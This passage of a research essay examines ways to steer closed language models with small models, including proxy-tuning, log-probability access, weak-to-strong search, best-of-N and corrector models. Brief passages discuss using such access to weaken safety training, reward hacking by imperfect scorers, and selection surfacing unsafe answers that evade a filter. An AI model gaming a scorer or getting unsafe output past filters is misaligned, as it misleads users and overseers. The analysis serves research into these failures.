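Liu and colleagues' trial on GPT-3.5 is the best-known use of proxy-tuning on a closed commercial model, and it shows how much a researcher could do with very limited access. They used the version OpenAI released in June 2023. It couldn't continue a partial answer, so they needed a test with one-token answers. They chose 3,531 multiple-choice questions from news sites, dated between June 2022 and December 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended.

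The small pair was a Llama 2 model and a copy trained further on news articles. To save computing, Liu and colleagues trained the copy only on articles retrieved for the test questions, though a broad collection of recent news would have been ideal. This tailored the copy to the test, so a small model trained on general news would probably have helped less.

The program adjusted only GPT-3.5's probabilities for the letters A to D. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

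| Answer | GPT-3.5 | Small, updated | Small, original | Ratio | Product | Share after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

GPT-3.5 alone would have answered A, but the news the small model was trained on changed the answer to B. The limit of five tokens did little harm because only the four answer letters mattered. The researchers dropped only the 1.8% of questions where none of those letters was among the top five tokens.

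Steering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers, a small but statistically significant gain (p < 0.0001). Even without steering, GPT-3.5 did far better than chance on events after its training data ended, perhaps because some answers could be guessed or because OpenAI had tuned it on more recent material. The updated small model scored only 37.2% by itself, so Liu and colleagues call the improvement weak-to-strong generalization. That term usually describes training a strong model on a weak one's labels, but here GPT-3.5's weights stayed the same.

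The trial showed that the arithmetic works with five log-probabilities and models from two companies. It didn't test what most people want from alignment, such as answers of several paragraphs that follow a set of rules.

### What current models return

The service that made the trial possible has since changed. In OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the entry of September 3 for GPT-6 Astra states that the model doesn't support log-probabilities or a custom temperature, and that users can't switch its reasoning off. The company's developer guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, connects these restrictions. It instructs developers to remove the settings for temperature and log-probabilities from their requests unless reasoning is off, which implies that a model still accepts them when it answers without reasoning. The result for the GPT-6 family is:

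| Model | Released in 2026 | Can reasoning be off? | Log-probabilities and custom temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | no | no |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | yes | only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | yes | only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | yes | only with reasoning off |

On November 17, OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls OpenAI's "new frontier model". TrustList, a software directory, says in its listing *GPT-6.2 Astra* that the model rejects requests to switch reasoning off. If OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 still holds, the model returns no log-probabilities. TrustList also says that OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning, the usual alternative to steering, for this model.

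The restriction is older than GPT-6. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and its documentation for reasoning models, including o3-pro and GPT-5, lists log-probabilities and token biases as unsupported settings. A sample GPT-5 reply in another Microsoft guide has an empty log-probability field. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Judging by the thread's title, some developers seem to have discovered the change when their programs stopped working. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, warns that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

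The GPT-6 guide doesn't mention token biases or continuation from partial text. It does describe mid-turn steering, which lets a customer send further instructions while the model is working. These instructions are added as a message for the model to read, and the customer can't alter what the model has already written.

Other companies have made different choices. Anthropic returned no log-probabilities for its Claude 3 and Claude 4 models, but it let customers write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. It withdrew this feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Google's cloud service offered the top 20 log-probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, and xAI's interface had a setting for up to eight. Alibaba returned the top five for Qwen-Plus, which Xie and colleagues used in their experiment, and also had a mode for continuing partial text. A model that both returns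 log-probabilities and continues partial text would allow a rough form of proxy-tuning on answers of any length. These details come from earlier models and may not hold for the same companies' models of late 2026, so a test request would be a sensible first step for anyone planning to steer one.

Since June 2026, OpenAI customers have also been able to request moderation scores along with an answer. These scores rate both the request and the answer for harmful content, so someone who generates several answers could use them to discard the worst. The categories are OpenAI's own, however, so they don't help a school or hospital that wants a model to follow its own rules. In October, OpenAI introduced a service in which GPT-6 Luna gives short answers of a set type to as many as 400 questions per request. This suits the kind of multiple-choice task that Liu and colleagues used, but the changelog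 mentions only answers, not probabilities.

### Repeating the trial today

Nobody could repeat the GPT-3.5 trial in its original form on GPT-6 Astra, or probably on GPT-6.2 Astra. It should be possible on GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off, but these models are smaller, and turning off their reasoning makes them less useful.

A customer could also estimate the missing probabilities by asking the flagship each question many times and counting the answers. With 100 attempts per question, the estimates would typically be within about five percentage points of the true values. Covering 3,531 questions would take about 353,000 requests. If each used 150 input tokens and 300 output tokens, including reasoning, the total at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices would be about $4,700, or half that with the discount TrustList lists for requests that can wait.

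These estimates would measure something different from GPT-3.5's log-probabilities, because the model would reason before each answer. On many questions it would probably give the same letter all 100 times. The other letters would then have an estimated probability of zero, which would stay zero when multiplied by any ratio. The true probability of a letter that never appears in 100 attempts could be as high as about 3%, but the customer would have to guess the value. Counting is also useless for longer answers, since a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice.

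The trial's original purpose was to update an old model with recent news, which is now easier to do by putting the articles in the large model's prompt. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 could read about 4,000 tokens at once, too few for ten news articles. TrustList gives the limit for GPT-6.2 Astra as just over a million. Ten articles of 1,000 tokens each would add 8 cents to the cost of a question. Pairs of small models make more sense for behavior that is hard to convey in a prompt, but the GPT-3.5 trial provides no evidence on this.

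### Why providers withhold probabilities

OpenAI gave no reason when it announced the loss of log-probabilities in GPT-6 Astra. The reason may be partly technical, since reasoning models may work badly or unpredictably when customers change how the models pick tokens. The company also removes control over temperature under the same condition, although a temperature setting reveals nothing secret about a model. Log-probabilities for the reasoning would also expose text that the company has chosen to hide.

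Any provider has further reasons to be careful about sharing probabilities. They reveal facts about a model's design that its developer may want to keep secret. They also make copying more efficient, because a small model learns more from a list of likely tokens than from the single token the large model wrote. And people can use guidance to weaken a model's safety training as well as to strengthen it.

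The concerns about secrecy and copying are mainly commercial, and both are weaker when a service returns probabilities for only a handful of top tokens than when it returns the full distribution. Withholding probabilities slows down rivals who want to copy a model, but they can also train on its plain text output, as the dispute over distillation shows.

The safety concern matters more because other people would bear the harm. A provider can't tell from a request for log-probabilities what the customer intends to do with them. Open-weight models give anyone the same opportunity, but they are several months behind the best closed models, and weakened safeguards could do the most damage with the newest capabilities. Providers therefore have reason to be more careful with flagships than with lesser models. OpenAI's current settings fit that pattern, though the company may have other reasons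 for them.

### The case for releasing them

Liu and colleagues end their paper by encouraging developers to share output probabilities "at a minimum". They argue that a company can keep its weights private and still let customers adapt the model. Their best support is an experiment with trivia questions on Llama 2, where all the probabilities were available. The untuned 70-billion-weight model answered 45.2% correctly. A 7-billion-weight model tuned on 88,000 trivia questions scored 55.8%, and the large model steered with it scored 62.7%. Tuning the large model directly gave 63.1%. For this kind of task, access to the probabilities allowed almost the same accuracy as access to the weights.

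Hiranandani and colleagues make a longer case. They describe access to logits as a middle ground between a service that returns only text and full release of the weights. Customers of a text-only service mostly depend on finding a good prompt, so the researchers tested whether logits would add anything to one. They first ran a program that searches for a good prompt automatically within a budget of 75 requests, then applied Plugin, their reweighting model, on top of the result. The large model was GPT-2 XL. The BLEU scores, which measure similarity to a reference text, were:

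| Task | Optimized prompt | Optimized prompt with Plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions from data | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Sentences from a database of facts | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Sentences containing given words | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Adidas product descriptions | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Plugin roughly doubled the score on the first two tasks and raised it even more on the third. But GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and is poor at following instructions, which puts prompting at a disadvantage. Current models can follow long and detailed prompts, so adding logits would probably help them less.

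Another experiment by Hiranandani and colleagues is closer to alignment because it corrects a bias. They trained Llama 3.1 only on descriptions of infrastructure, then asked it to describe people as well. Only 18% of its sentences were about people. With Plugin, trained on a more balanced set of examples, the share rose to 71%. In a second version, they trained the model on sentences about men, and Plugin raised the share of sentences about women from 10% to 32%. The small model could thus counteract a fault in a large model without changing its weights. However, the researchers had introduced the fault themselves and knew which examples would correct it, whereas people who use a commercial model have to find its biases first.

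Three people also compared 100 Adidas descriptions by Llama 3.1 with Plugin against those it wrote from a prompt with three examples. They found the Plugin version closer to the company's real text 81% of the time. This is more persuasive than the BLEU scores, but it doesn't show whether the small model could have done just as well alone. Its BLEU score on this task suggests it might have.

Hiranandani and colleagues also argue from privacy. They write that many companies don't want to hand their data to a provider's tuning service, and that with logits they could train a small model themselves. This gives them only limited privacy, because training Plugin requires the large model's probabilities for every example, and the examples still pass through the provider's machines. If the service returns log-probabilities only for its own answers, and not for text the customer supplies, it would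 have to process each example token by token.

Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting tokens may not be enough for complex reasoning, because it leaves the model's internal workings unchanged. This is a serious limitation now that the leading closed models are reasoning models.

A small model fitted to a particular large one also goes out of date. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship after 75 days. It offers the model behind ChatGPT under a fixed name, chat-latest, and the changelog lists four versions of it between late May and early October 2026. A Plugin model trained on one of them might make the wrong corrections a few weeks later. An ordinary small pair, which learns nothing from the large model, would need new tests but not necessarily new training.

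Overall, the evidence supports releasing a limited number of log-probabilities for models that pose little danger. The evidence is weaker for flagships, because the supporting experiments mostly used old or small models and no published result shows that customers could use log-probabilities to make a current flagship much safer or more useful.

### Steering on the provider's servers

A provider could allow steering without releasing any probabilities by running the small models itself. The customer would upload a pair of small models or a reweighting model. The provider would add the scores from the uploaded models to the large model's scores at every step and return only the finished text.

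This would give the program the full distribution without anyone sending 200 megabytes per answer or paying to resend the text at every token. The program could apply the adjustment to hidden reasoning as well as to the visible answer. The provider could convert between vocabularies internally, so customers wouldn't need its tokenizer. Companies worried about privacy would upload a model trained on their data instead of the data itself, although the model could still reproduce parts of that data.

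Providers already let customers restrict the choice of tokens in simpler ways. GPT-6 supports Structured Outputs, which keeps answers within a format the customer specifies, such as a form with named fields. Microsoft lists a feature for OpenAI's reasoning models that constrains responses with a formal grammar. These features control the form of an answer and have little influence on its content, but they show that a company can apply a customer's rules during generation without revealing the probabilities.

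A small pair would be more expensive to run than a grammar. Two 7-billion-weight models take up about 28 gigabytes of memory. Because each customer would have a different pair, the provider couldn't process many customers' requests together on the same small models, as it normally does with a shared model to keep costs down. In the ThinkLogit experiment, adding two small models made a 32-billion-weight model about 25% slower. The extra computing would be proportionally less for a much larger flagship model.

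The provider would also keep control over safety. It could test each small model before accepting it, limit how far the adjustment may change any token's score, and apply its usual checks to the result. OpenAI already monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment while the model carries out tasks for customers, and according to the changelog, these checks can stop a conversation for review. Customers would have to trust the provider to run their small model as promised, because they would see only the text. It is unknown how well this arrangement would work, because in all the closed-model experiments described so far, the researchers combined the scores themselves.

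A simpler option is to give log-probabilities only to customers the provider has approved. OpenAI restricts access to some of its specialized models in this way. Organizations must apply to use GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, and may use it only for internal research. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has two levels of access and requires separate approval for the models that can reproduce attacks. A similar scheme for log-probabilities would address the safety concern more directly than withholding them from everyone, at least for customers with a clear purpose and a reputation to protect. But it would exclude most individuals and small organizations, who are also the least able to pay for other ways of adapting a model.

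### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders much deeper access than any customer has. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

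OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes the agreements. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This access lets evaluators check what a company says about its models against what happens inside the company. Customers benefit indirectly by learning more about the model they are paying for, but they don't receive log-probabilities, the ability to continue a partial answer, or any other means of changing how the model behaves. If an evaluator found that a model was too willing to flatter its users, for example, a customer who read the report would still have only the prompt and the finished text to work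 with.

Evaluators could help determine how much customers lose without log-probabilities. If their agreements allowed it, they could steer a current flagship with a pair of small open models, first using the flagship's full token distribution and then only its top 20 or top five tokens, and compare each result with what a well-written prompt achieves. They could also measure how easily someone could use the same access to weaken the model's safety training. The companies could publish the results without revealing the probabilities. There would be little reason to release log-probabilities if a good prompt did as well as steering, but withholding them would be harder to justify if steering did much better and added little risk.

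## Letting a small model choose among pieces the large model writes

A customer who can't read or change a closed model's probabilities can still ask it for several pieces of text and keep the best one. A pair of small models can score the pieces, because the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a passage works as a reward, whatever the passage's length. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, a method that doesn't need the large model's probabilities.

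### How the search works

The user chooses three numbers: how many partial answers to keep (W), how many continuations to request for each (K), and how many tokens each continuation should have (L). The program then repeats three steps:

1. The large model writes K continuations of L tokens for each of the W partial answers, which gives W × K candidates.
2. Both small models read each candidate from the start of the answer. Its score is the tuned model's log-probability minus the untuned model's.
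3. The program keeps the W candidates with the highest scores and discards the others.

It stops when every answer it has kept is complete, and returns the one with the highest score.

The simplest version has W = 1 and K = 2. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is any good, and someone has tuned the small model to give frank feedback. With invented numbers and continuations of about eight tokens, two rounds might look like this:

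| Round | Candidate | Small tuned | Small untuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a fantastic plan! You have clearly | −19.0 | −16.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | The idea is sound, but the budget | −17.5 | −18.7 | +1.2 |
| 2 | The idea is sound, but the budget looks a little tight, which is normal. | −31.0 | −31.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | The idea is sound, but the budget leaves out rent and staff wages. | −30.2 | −33.0 | +2.8 |

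The program drops the flattering opening after the first round and the vague sentence after the second. The two small models contributed only a preference for frankness. The large model found the hole in the budget, which the small models might have missed on their own.

The models exchange only text, and each uses its own tokenizer, so the small pair can have any vocabulary and come from any family. The output also stays fluent, because every piece comes from the unmodified large model.

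### Why an unfinished answer can have a score

The method relies on the small pair to judge an answer before it is complete. The formula for the best possible tuned model shows why this can work. Let *s* be the beginning of an answer. Adding up T(*y*) = U(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z over every complete answer *y* that begins with *s* gives:

> T(*s*)/U(*s*) = average of exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z

The average is over the untuned small model's possible completions of *s*, so an opening gets a high score if it tends to lead to high-reward answers. But the score is based on how the small model would continue, and the large model may continue differently.

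In the earlier example of the rude chatbot, 45% of the large model's replies contain an insult, always after the opening "Frankly", which the small pair scores the same as "Well". If each piece were one token long, the program would not favor "Well" over "Frankly". If the pieces are long enough to include the remark that follows, the pair scores the insult itself. With two candidates, the program returns an insult only when both contain one, which happens 20% of the time. With four candidates, the rate of insults falls to 4%, compared with 25% under proxy-tuning.

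Longer pieces are thus easier to judge, but shorter ones let the program correct the answer more often. Where a piece ends also matters. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that the rewards of partial and finished answers agreed much better when the partial answer ended at a natural break in meaning than when it ended after a fixed number of tokens.

### The 2024 experiments

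Zhou and colleagues began with two simple tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts. For each task, a separate reward model took the place of human judges, picking the preferred text in each training pair and later grading the results. The small pair, GPT-2 with 124 million weights before and after preference tuning, steered larger GPT-2 models, Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights and Llama 3 models with 8 billion. The program kept four partial answers and requested four five-token continuations of each.

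On summaries, the search clearly beat both proxy-tuning and best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It came close to tuning the large models directly, even though most of the large models already wrote better summaries than the tuned GPT-2. On film reviews, proxy-tuning did better than the search wherever the vocabularies matched. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a positive tone mostly requires swapping single words, such as "love" for "hate", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. The best settings fit this explanation. The search worked best on reviews when it kept a single partial answer and requested 16 short continuations, and on summaries when it kept eight partial answers and requested two continuations of each, presumably because a summary with an unpromising start can still turn out well.

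The second set of experiments is closer to the situation of someone with a closed model, because the large models had already been tuned. Zhou and colleagues took two ready-made pairs with 7 billion weights, called Zephyr and Tulu, and used them on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and the test corrected for its preference for long answers. The win rates, in percent, were:

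| Steered model | Alone | Proxy-tuning, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
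| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (closed) | 16.0 | – | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

On their own, the tuned Zephyr model had a win rate of 13.2% and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%, so both pairs improved models much stronger than themselves. Proxy-tuning worked only where the vocabularies matched, and even then the Zephyr pair made the two Llama 2 models slightly worse.

For the closed model, searching piece by piece had only a small advantage over picking the best of four complete answers (best-of-N). With Zephyr, the search gained 4.1 points and best-of-N gained 3.6. With Tulu, the gains were 3.8 and 2.6. The paper describes the search as significantly better on this model, but with 805 requests, the half-point difference with Zephyr could easily be chance. The pieces were 100 tokens long to save money, which left few opportunities to correct an answer. The test may also overstate the method's benefit,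 because GPT-4 supplied the preferences that both tuned models learned from, and a version of GPT-4 was the judge.

A later comparison was less favorable. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a pair of Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion weights each to steer eight open models, and graded the answers with two reward models. Weak-to-strong search improved the average grade in 11 of the 16 cases and lowered it in the other five. Best-of-N also improved it in 11. Ding and colleagues' own method, a more elaborate tree search that can return to an earlier branch, improved it in all 16. But their program uses the large model's token probabilities to decide which branches to explore, so it would not work with most closed services.

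### What the search needs and what it costs

Weak-to-strong search still needs the provider to let the large model continue partial text, because after each round the model has to carry on from the pieces that the pair of small models chose. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could do this, since it continued whatever text it received, but several leading services no longer allow it.

Where a service does allow it, the user pays for the discarded pieces and for sending the growing text again and again. Take a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 400 tokens, with L = 100 and W = K = 2. The program needs four rounds of four pieces each:

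| Round | Text read for each piece | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 2,400 | 400 |
| 3 | 700 | 2,800 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 3,200 | 400 |
| Total | | 10,400 | 1,600 |

At $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, this would cost about 15 cents, compared with 2 cents for a single answer and 8 cents for the best of four. Using 25-token pieces would raise the input to 44,000 tokens and the price to about 42 cents. Discounts for repeated input would lower all of these prices except that of a single answer. The large model can write the four pieces in a round at the same time, so the user wouldn't wait much longer than usual.

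### When only finished answers are available

Without continuation, the method reduces to best-of-N, the special case in which W is 1 and each piece is a complete answer. Best-of-N needs only finished text from the provider, so it works with every service that can give more than one answer to the same request. It also suits models that hide their reasoning. Each answer comes from a separate run of that reasoning, so choosing an answer also selects the hidden reasoning that led to it.

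Agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, let a small model select piece by piece again. A web agent reads a page, replies with one action, such as a click, and then reads the next page. Each action is a complete reply, so the small model can choose among several candidates at every step without needing partial text. It has to choose before the agent acts, because some actions, such as booking a flight, can't simply be undone.

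Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, tested this on two closed models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They trained open models with 3 and 8 billion weights on about 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions. The trained model first writes a checklist of what the task requires, then scores each action by how far it advances the items on the list. At every step, the closed model proposed five actions and the program carried out the one with the highest score. The number of tasks completed, out of 165, was:

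| Scorer | GPT-4o mini acting | GPT-4o acting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini, given a checklist | 40 | 44 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion weights | 53 | 61 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion weights | 57 | 65 |

With the larger scorer, GPT-4o mini completed more tasks than GPT-4o did without one. Training to score actions mattered more than general ability. In a separate test on the same kind of website, GPT-4o mini ranked the right action first at every step in 15% of the tasks, compared with 85% for the larger Web-Shepherd model.

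Programming agents have shown similar gains. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained scorers, called critics, on 80,000 attempts at fixing software problems. GPT-4o solved 22% of 50 test problems by itself, 29% when a critic chose each action, 34% when a critic chose the best of five complete attempts, and 40% with both. Selecting actions added little to the cost, because agents read far more text than they write, and extra candidates only increase the amount they write.

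Customers can also save money by sampling only as many attempts as they need. The developers of OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, trained a critic to choose among solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model (All Hands AI, *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*). A later test (OpenHands, 2026) included only problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. A random choice among eight attempts was right 57.9% of the time, and the critic's choice was right 73.8% of the time. Stopping as soon as the critic gave an attempt a high enough score worked about as well as having it choose among all eight, and took only 1.35 attempts on average.

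### Choosing a scorer

None of these agents used a pair of small models. Any program that can score text can choose among finished pieces, and an ordinary reward model outputs a score directly. Chunk-by-chunk search doesn't need a pair either, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) runs the same algorithm with a reward model instead. With a closed model that has no available siblings, using a reward model avoids having to find a suitable pair.

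A dedicated reward model is probably the better choice as well. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the two kinds of scorer using models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and the log-ratio consistently did worse. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap even when both scorers started from the same model and learned from the same data. The log-ratio depends more on exact wording, so it is less reliable for text worded differently from its training examples, which is a serious weakness when another company's model writes the text. A pair is more convenient, though, since anyone can download a tuned model and its untuned version and start at once.

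The scorer can also be very small. *BBox-Adapter* (2024) adapted GPT-3.5 to new tasks with a model of 0.1 to 0.3 billion weights, without using the large model's weights or probabilities.

### What selection can't reach

A scorer can't pick an answer that the large model never writes. If a behavior appears in 1% of the large model's answers, the chance that at least one of 16 answers shows it is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The chance rises to 63% with 100 answers and 95% with 300. Picking one of N answers can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as it was before.

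Adding logits has no such limit. Suppose the behavior depends on the first token, which has a probability of 1%, and the small pair adds 5 to that token's logit. This multiplies the token's weight by about 148 and raises its probability to 60% in a single pass. Best-of-N would need about 91 answers to have the same chance of producing the token, even with a perfect scorer. This is why proxy-tuning could make Llama 2 put four hash signs before nearly every final answer, although the model would almost never have given a scorer an answer in that format to choose.

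Searching piece by piece relaxes the limit for behavior that builds up gradually. Suppose a good answer needs four good passages in a row, and the large model writes each one with a probability of 30%. Only 0.8% of its complete answers are then good, so the best of 16 is good only 12% of the time. If the program instead chooses among 16 versions of each passage, the answer is good 99% of the time, and the large model writes no more text than before. The calculation assumes that the scorer can recognize a good passage as soon as it is written. If a good first passage is very rare, searching in pieces helps no more than best-of-N.

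Customers can give the small model better answers to choose from by changing the large model's prompt. But the best prompt for a single answer may not be the best one for selection, as *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) points out. One prompt might always produce answers worth 6 out of 10, while another produces a 9 a quarter of the time and a 3 otherwise. The first is better on average, but with eight answers and a good scorer, the second yields a 9 about 90% of the time. People who plan to use best-of-N should therefore test their prompts that way.

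Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured how much of the possible gain from making several attempts a selector can capture. They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, on 500 programming problems. It solved 67.0% with one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of the problems. The selector first rejected attempts that looked wrong, then compared the rest in pairs, and chose a correct one on 76.4% of the problems. On 89% of the problems it got wrong, none of the eight attempts was correct, so a better selector couldn't have helped. With 16 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose only to 79.2%.

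A selector can be useful without being very accurate. If a model picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, a majority of 25 independent votes picks it about 85% of the time. But votes from the same small model aren't independent when the model has a blind spot, and repeating the question doesn't add information. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the effect of adding information, using a fixed set of attempts by an open Qwen model. Letting the selector read the rest of the software project raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 24% to 40%.

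The selected GPT-5.4 nano answers scored 76.4% and cost about a dollar per problem. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, reportedly achieved the same score for about the same price. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it suggests that customers who only want more correct answers could often pay for a better model instead. The case for selection is stronger when the customer wants something a better model wouldn't provide, such as answers that follow a particular school's rules.

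### When the scorer is wrong

Sampling more answers gives the large model more chances to write something good, but also something that the scorer overrates. In the example of the rude chatbot, a polite reply that opens with "Frankly" scores higher than one that opens with "Well", though a user may like them equally. Only 5% of the large model's replies are polite and open with "Frankly". With 16 candidates, the program would return no insults, but 56% of its replies would open with "Frankly", only because the small pair happens to score that opening higher.

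Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which increasing N in best-of-N with an imperfect scorer must eventually make answers worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on grade-school mathematics first rose and then fell as the scorer chose from more answers.

A weak scorer is a greater danger to a strong model than to a weak one, because the strong model's usual choices are better. In the web experiment, GPT-4o completed eight fewer tasks when GPT-4o mini scored its actions, while GPT-4o mini's own results barely changed with the same scorer. Kim and colleagues ran too few tasks to rule out chance, but the result fits the theory. A scorer that can't distinguish a strong model's good actions from its bad ones will often replace the model's usual choice for no good reason.

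Safety filters have the same problem. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, and a filter blocks nine out of ten of those and none of the safe ones. About one in a thousand of the answers that pass is then unsafe, so a set of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing an unsafe one. If a customer chooses from that set with a helpfulness scorer that rates unsafe answers highly because they comply fully with a harmful request, the customer will get the unsafe answer. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies this failure, in which selection favors unsafe answers that the filter missed.

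Adding scores to the large model's predictions can go wrong in a similar way. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a method that adds a reward to each token. As the method's strength increased, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 judged the steered answers at least as good as the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. Selection with a small N is safer in this respect because a small N limits both the benefit and the damage. With four candidates, a bad scorer can make an odd answer at most four times as likely. In proxy-tuning, a single unreliable ratio can make an odd token a hundred times as likely.

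Several papers offer remedies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* includes a procedure for finding the point at which further selection stops helping. *From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes unusual answers, which the scorer judges least reliably, and accuracy then kept rising with N. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and accepts or rejects the new version at random, with odds that depend on the reward, so it doesn't always take the highest-scoring answer. With enough repetitions, its answers follow the distribution that ideal tuning would produce. The method needs no probabilities from the large model, but it too requires continuation from partial text, because it rewrites the end of an answer.

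Customers of a text-only service can avoid setting N too high by having people rate the chosen answers to about a hundred requests at N = 1, 4 and 16. If the scorer's scores rise between 4 and 16 while the human ratings fall, the scorer is no longer a reliable measure of quality, and 4 is the better choice.

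## Guiding a closed model through advice, prompts and revisions

Selection can only keep text that the large model has already written. A small model can have more influence by changing the text the large model reads or by rewriting its answer. Both are forms of text-level guidance, and most versions need only finished text from the provider.

### Rewriting the request or the answer

Early systems of this kind changed the request. In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (2023), a small model writes a hint for each request, such as a list of keywords that a summary should contain, and the large model receives both. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023) uses a small model trained on people's preferences between answers to reword the whole request. This raised ChatGPT's win rate against its own original answers by 22%, and GPT-4's by 10%. More recently, *RLPE*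 (2026) trains a Qwen model with 9 billion weights to write prompts for an open model, then tries the same prompts on closed models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to read a request and a large model's finished answer, then write a corrected version. Each of the 50,000 training examples contained a request, an answer from an open model, and a revision by GPT-4, a large Llama 2 model or a person. The researchers first trained the small model to copy answers unchanged, then to correct them. They argue that improving an answer takes less ability than writing one, so a small model can do it for a much larger one. They used the same corrector, without retraining, on 11 models, including the closed GPT-4 and Claude 2.

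Each corrector's score is the share of answers it improved minus the share it made worse. When correcting GPT-4, a model with 7 billion weights scored 17.5% for helpfulness and 26.9% for harmlessness on two sets of sensitive requests, but −1.2% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Smaller and larger correctors also left GPT-4's truthfulness flat or slightly lower. This is to be expected, since a small model can often recognize an offensive sentence but usually knows fewer facts than the model it is correcting.

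A corrector also has to reproduce the parts of an answer it isn't changing, which is risky with a long program or a legal argument. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) reduces this risk by instructing its corrector to return nothing when an answer is harmless, so the user can receive the original. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time and has the large model continue from the corrected text. This gives the small model less to rewrite at once, but the large model must be able to continue from partial text.

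Methods with more access to the model can do better. *SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2025) compares a model's predictions with and without a written instruction and then amplifies the difference, which requires log-probabilities. On eight open models, it scored well above the 7-billion-parameter corrector in helpfulness and honesty, and about level in harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favors *SDA*, because GPT-4.1 both set the steering strength and judged the results.

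### How Advisor Models work

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, train a small open model to write advice for each request. The closed model reads the request and the advice, then answers. Their method, Advisor Models, differs from the early prompt rewriters in that nobody has to supply examples of good advice. The advisor learns from how well the closed model's answers turn out:

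1. The advisor reads a request and writes several different pieces of advice.
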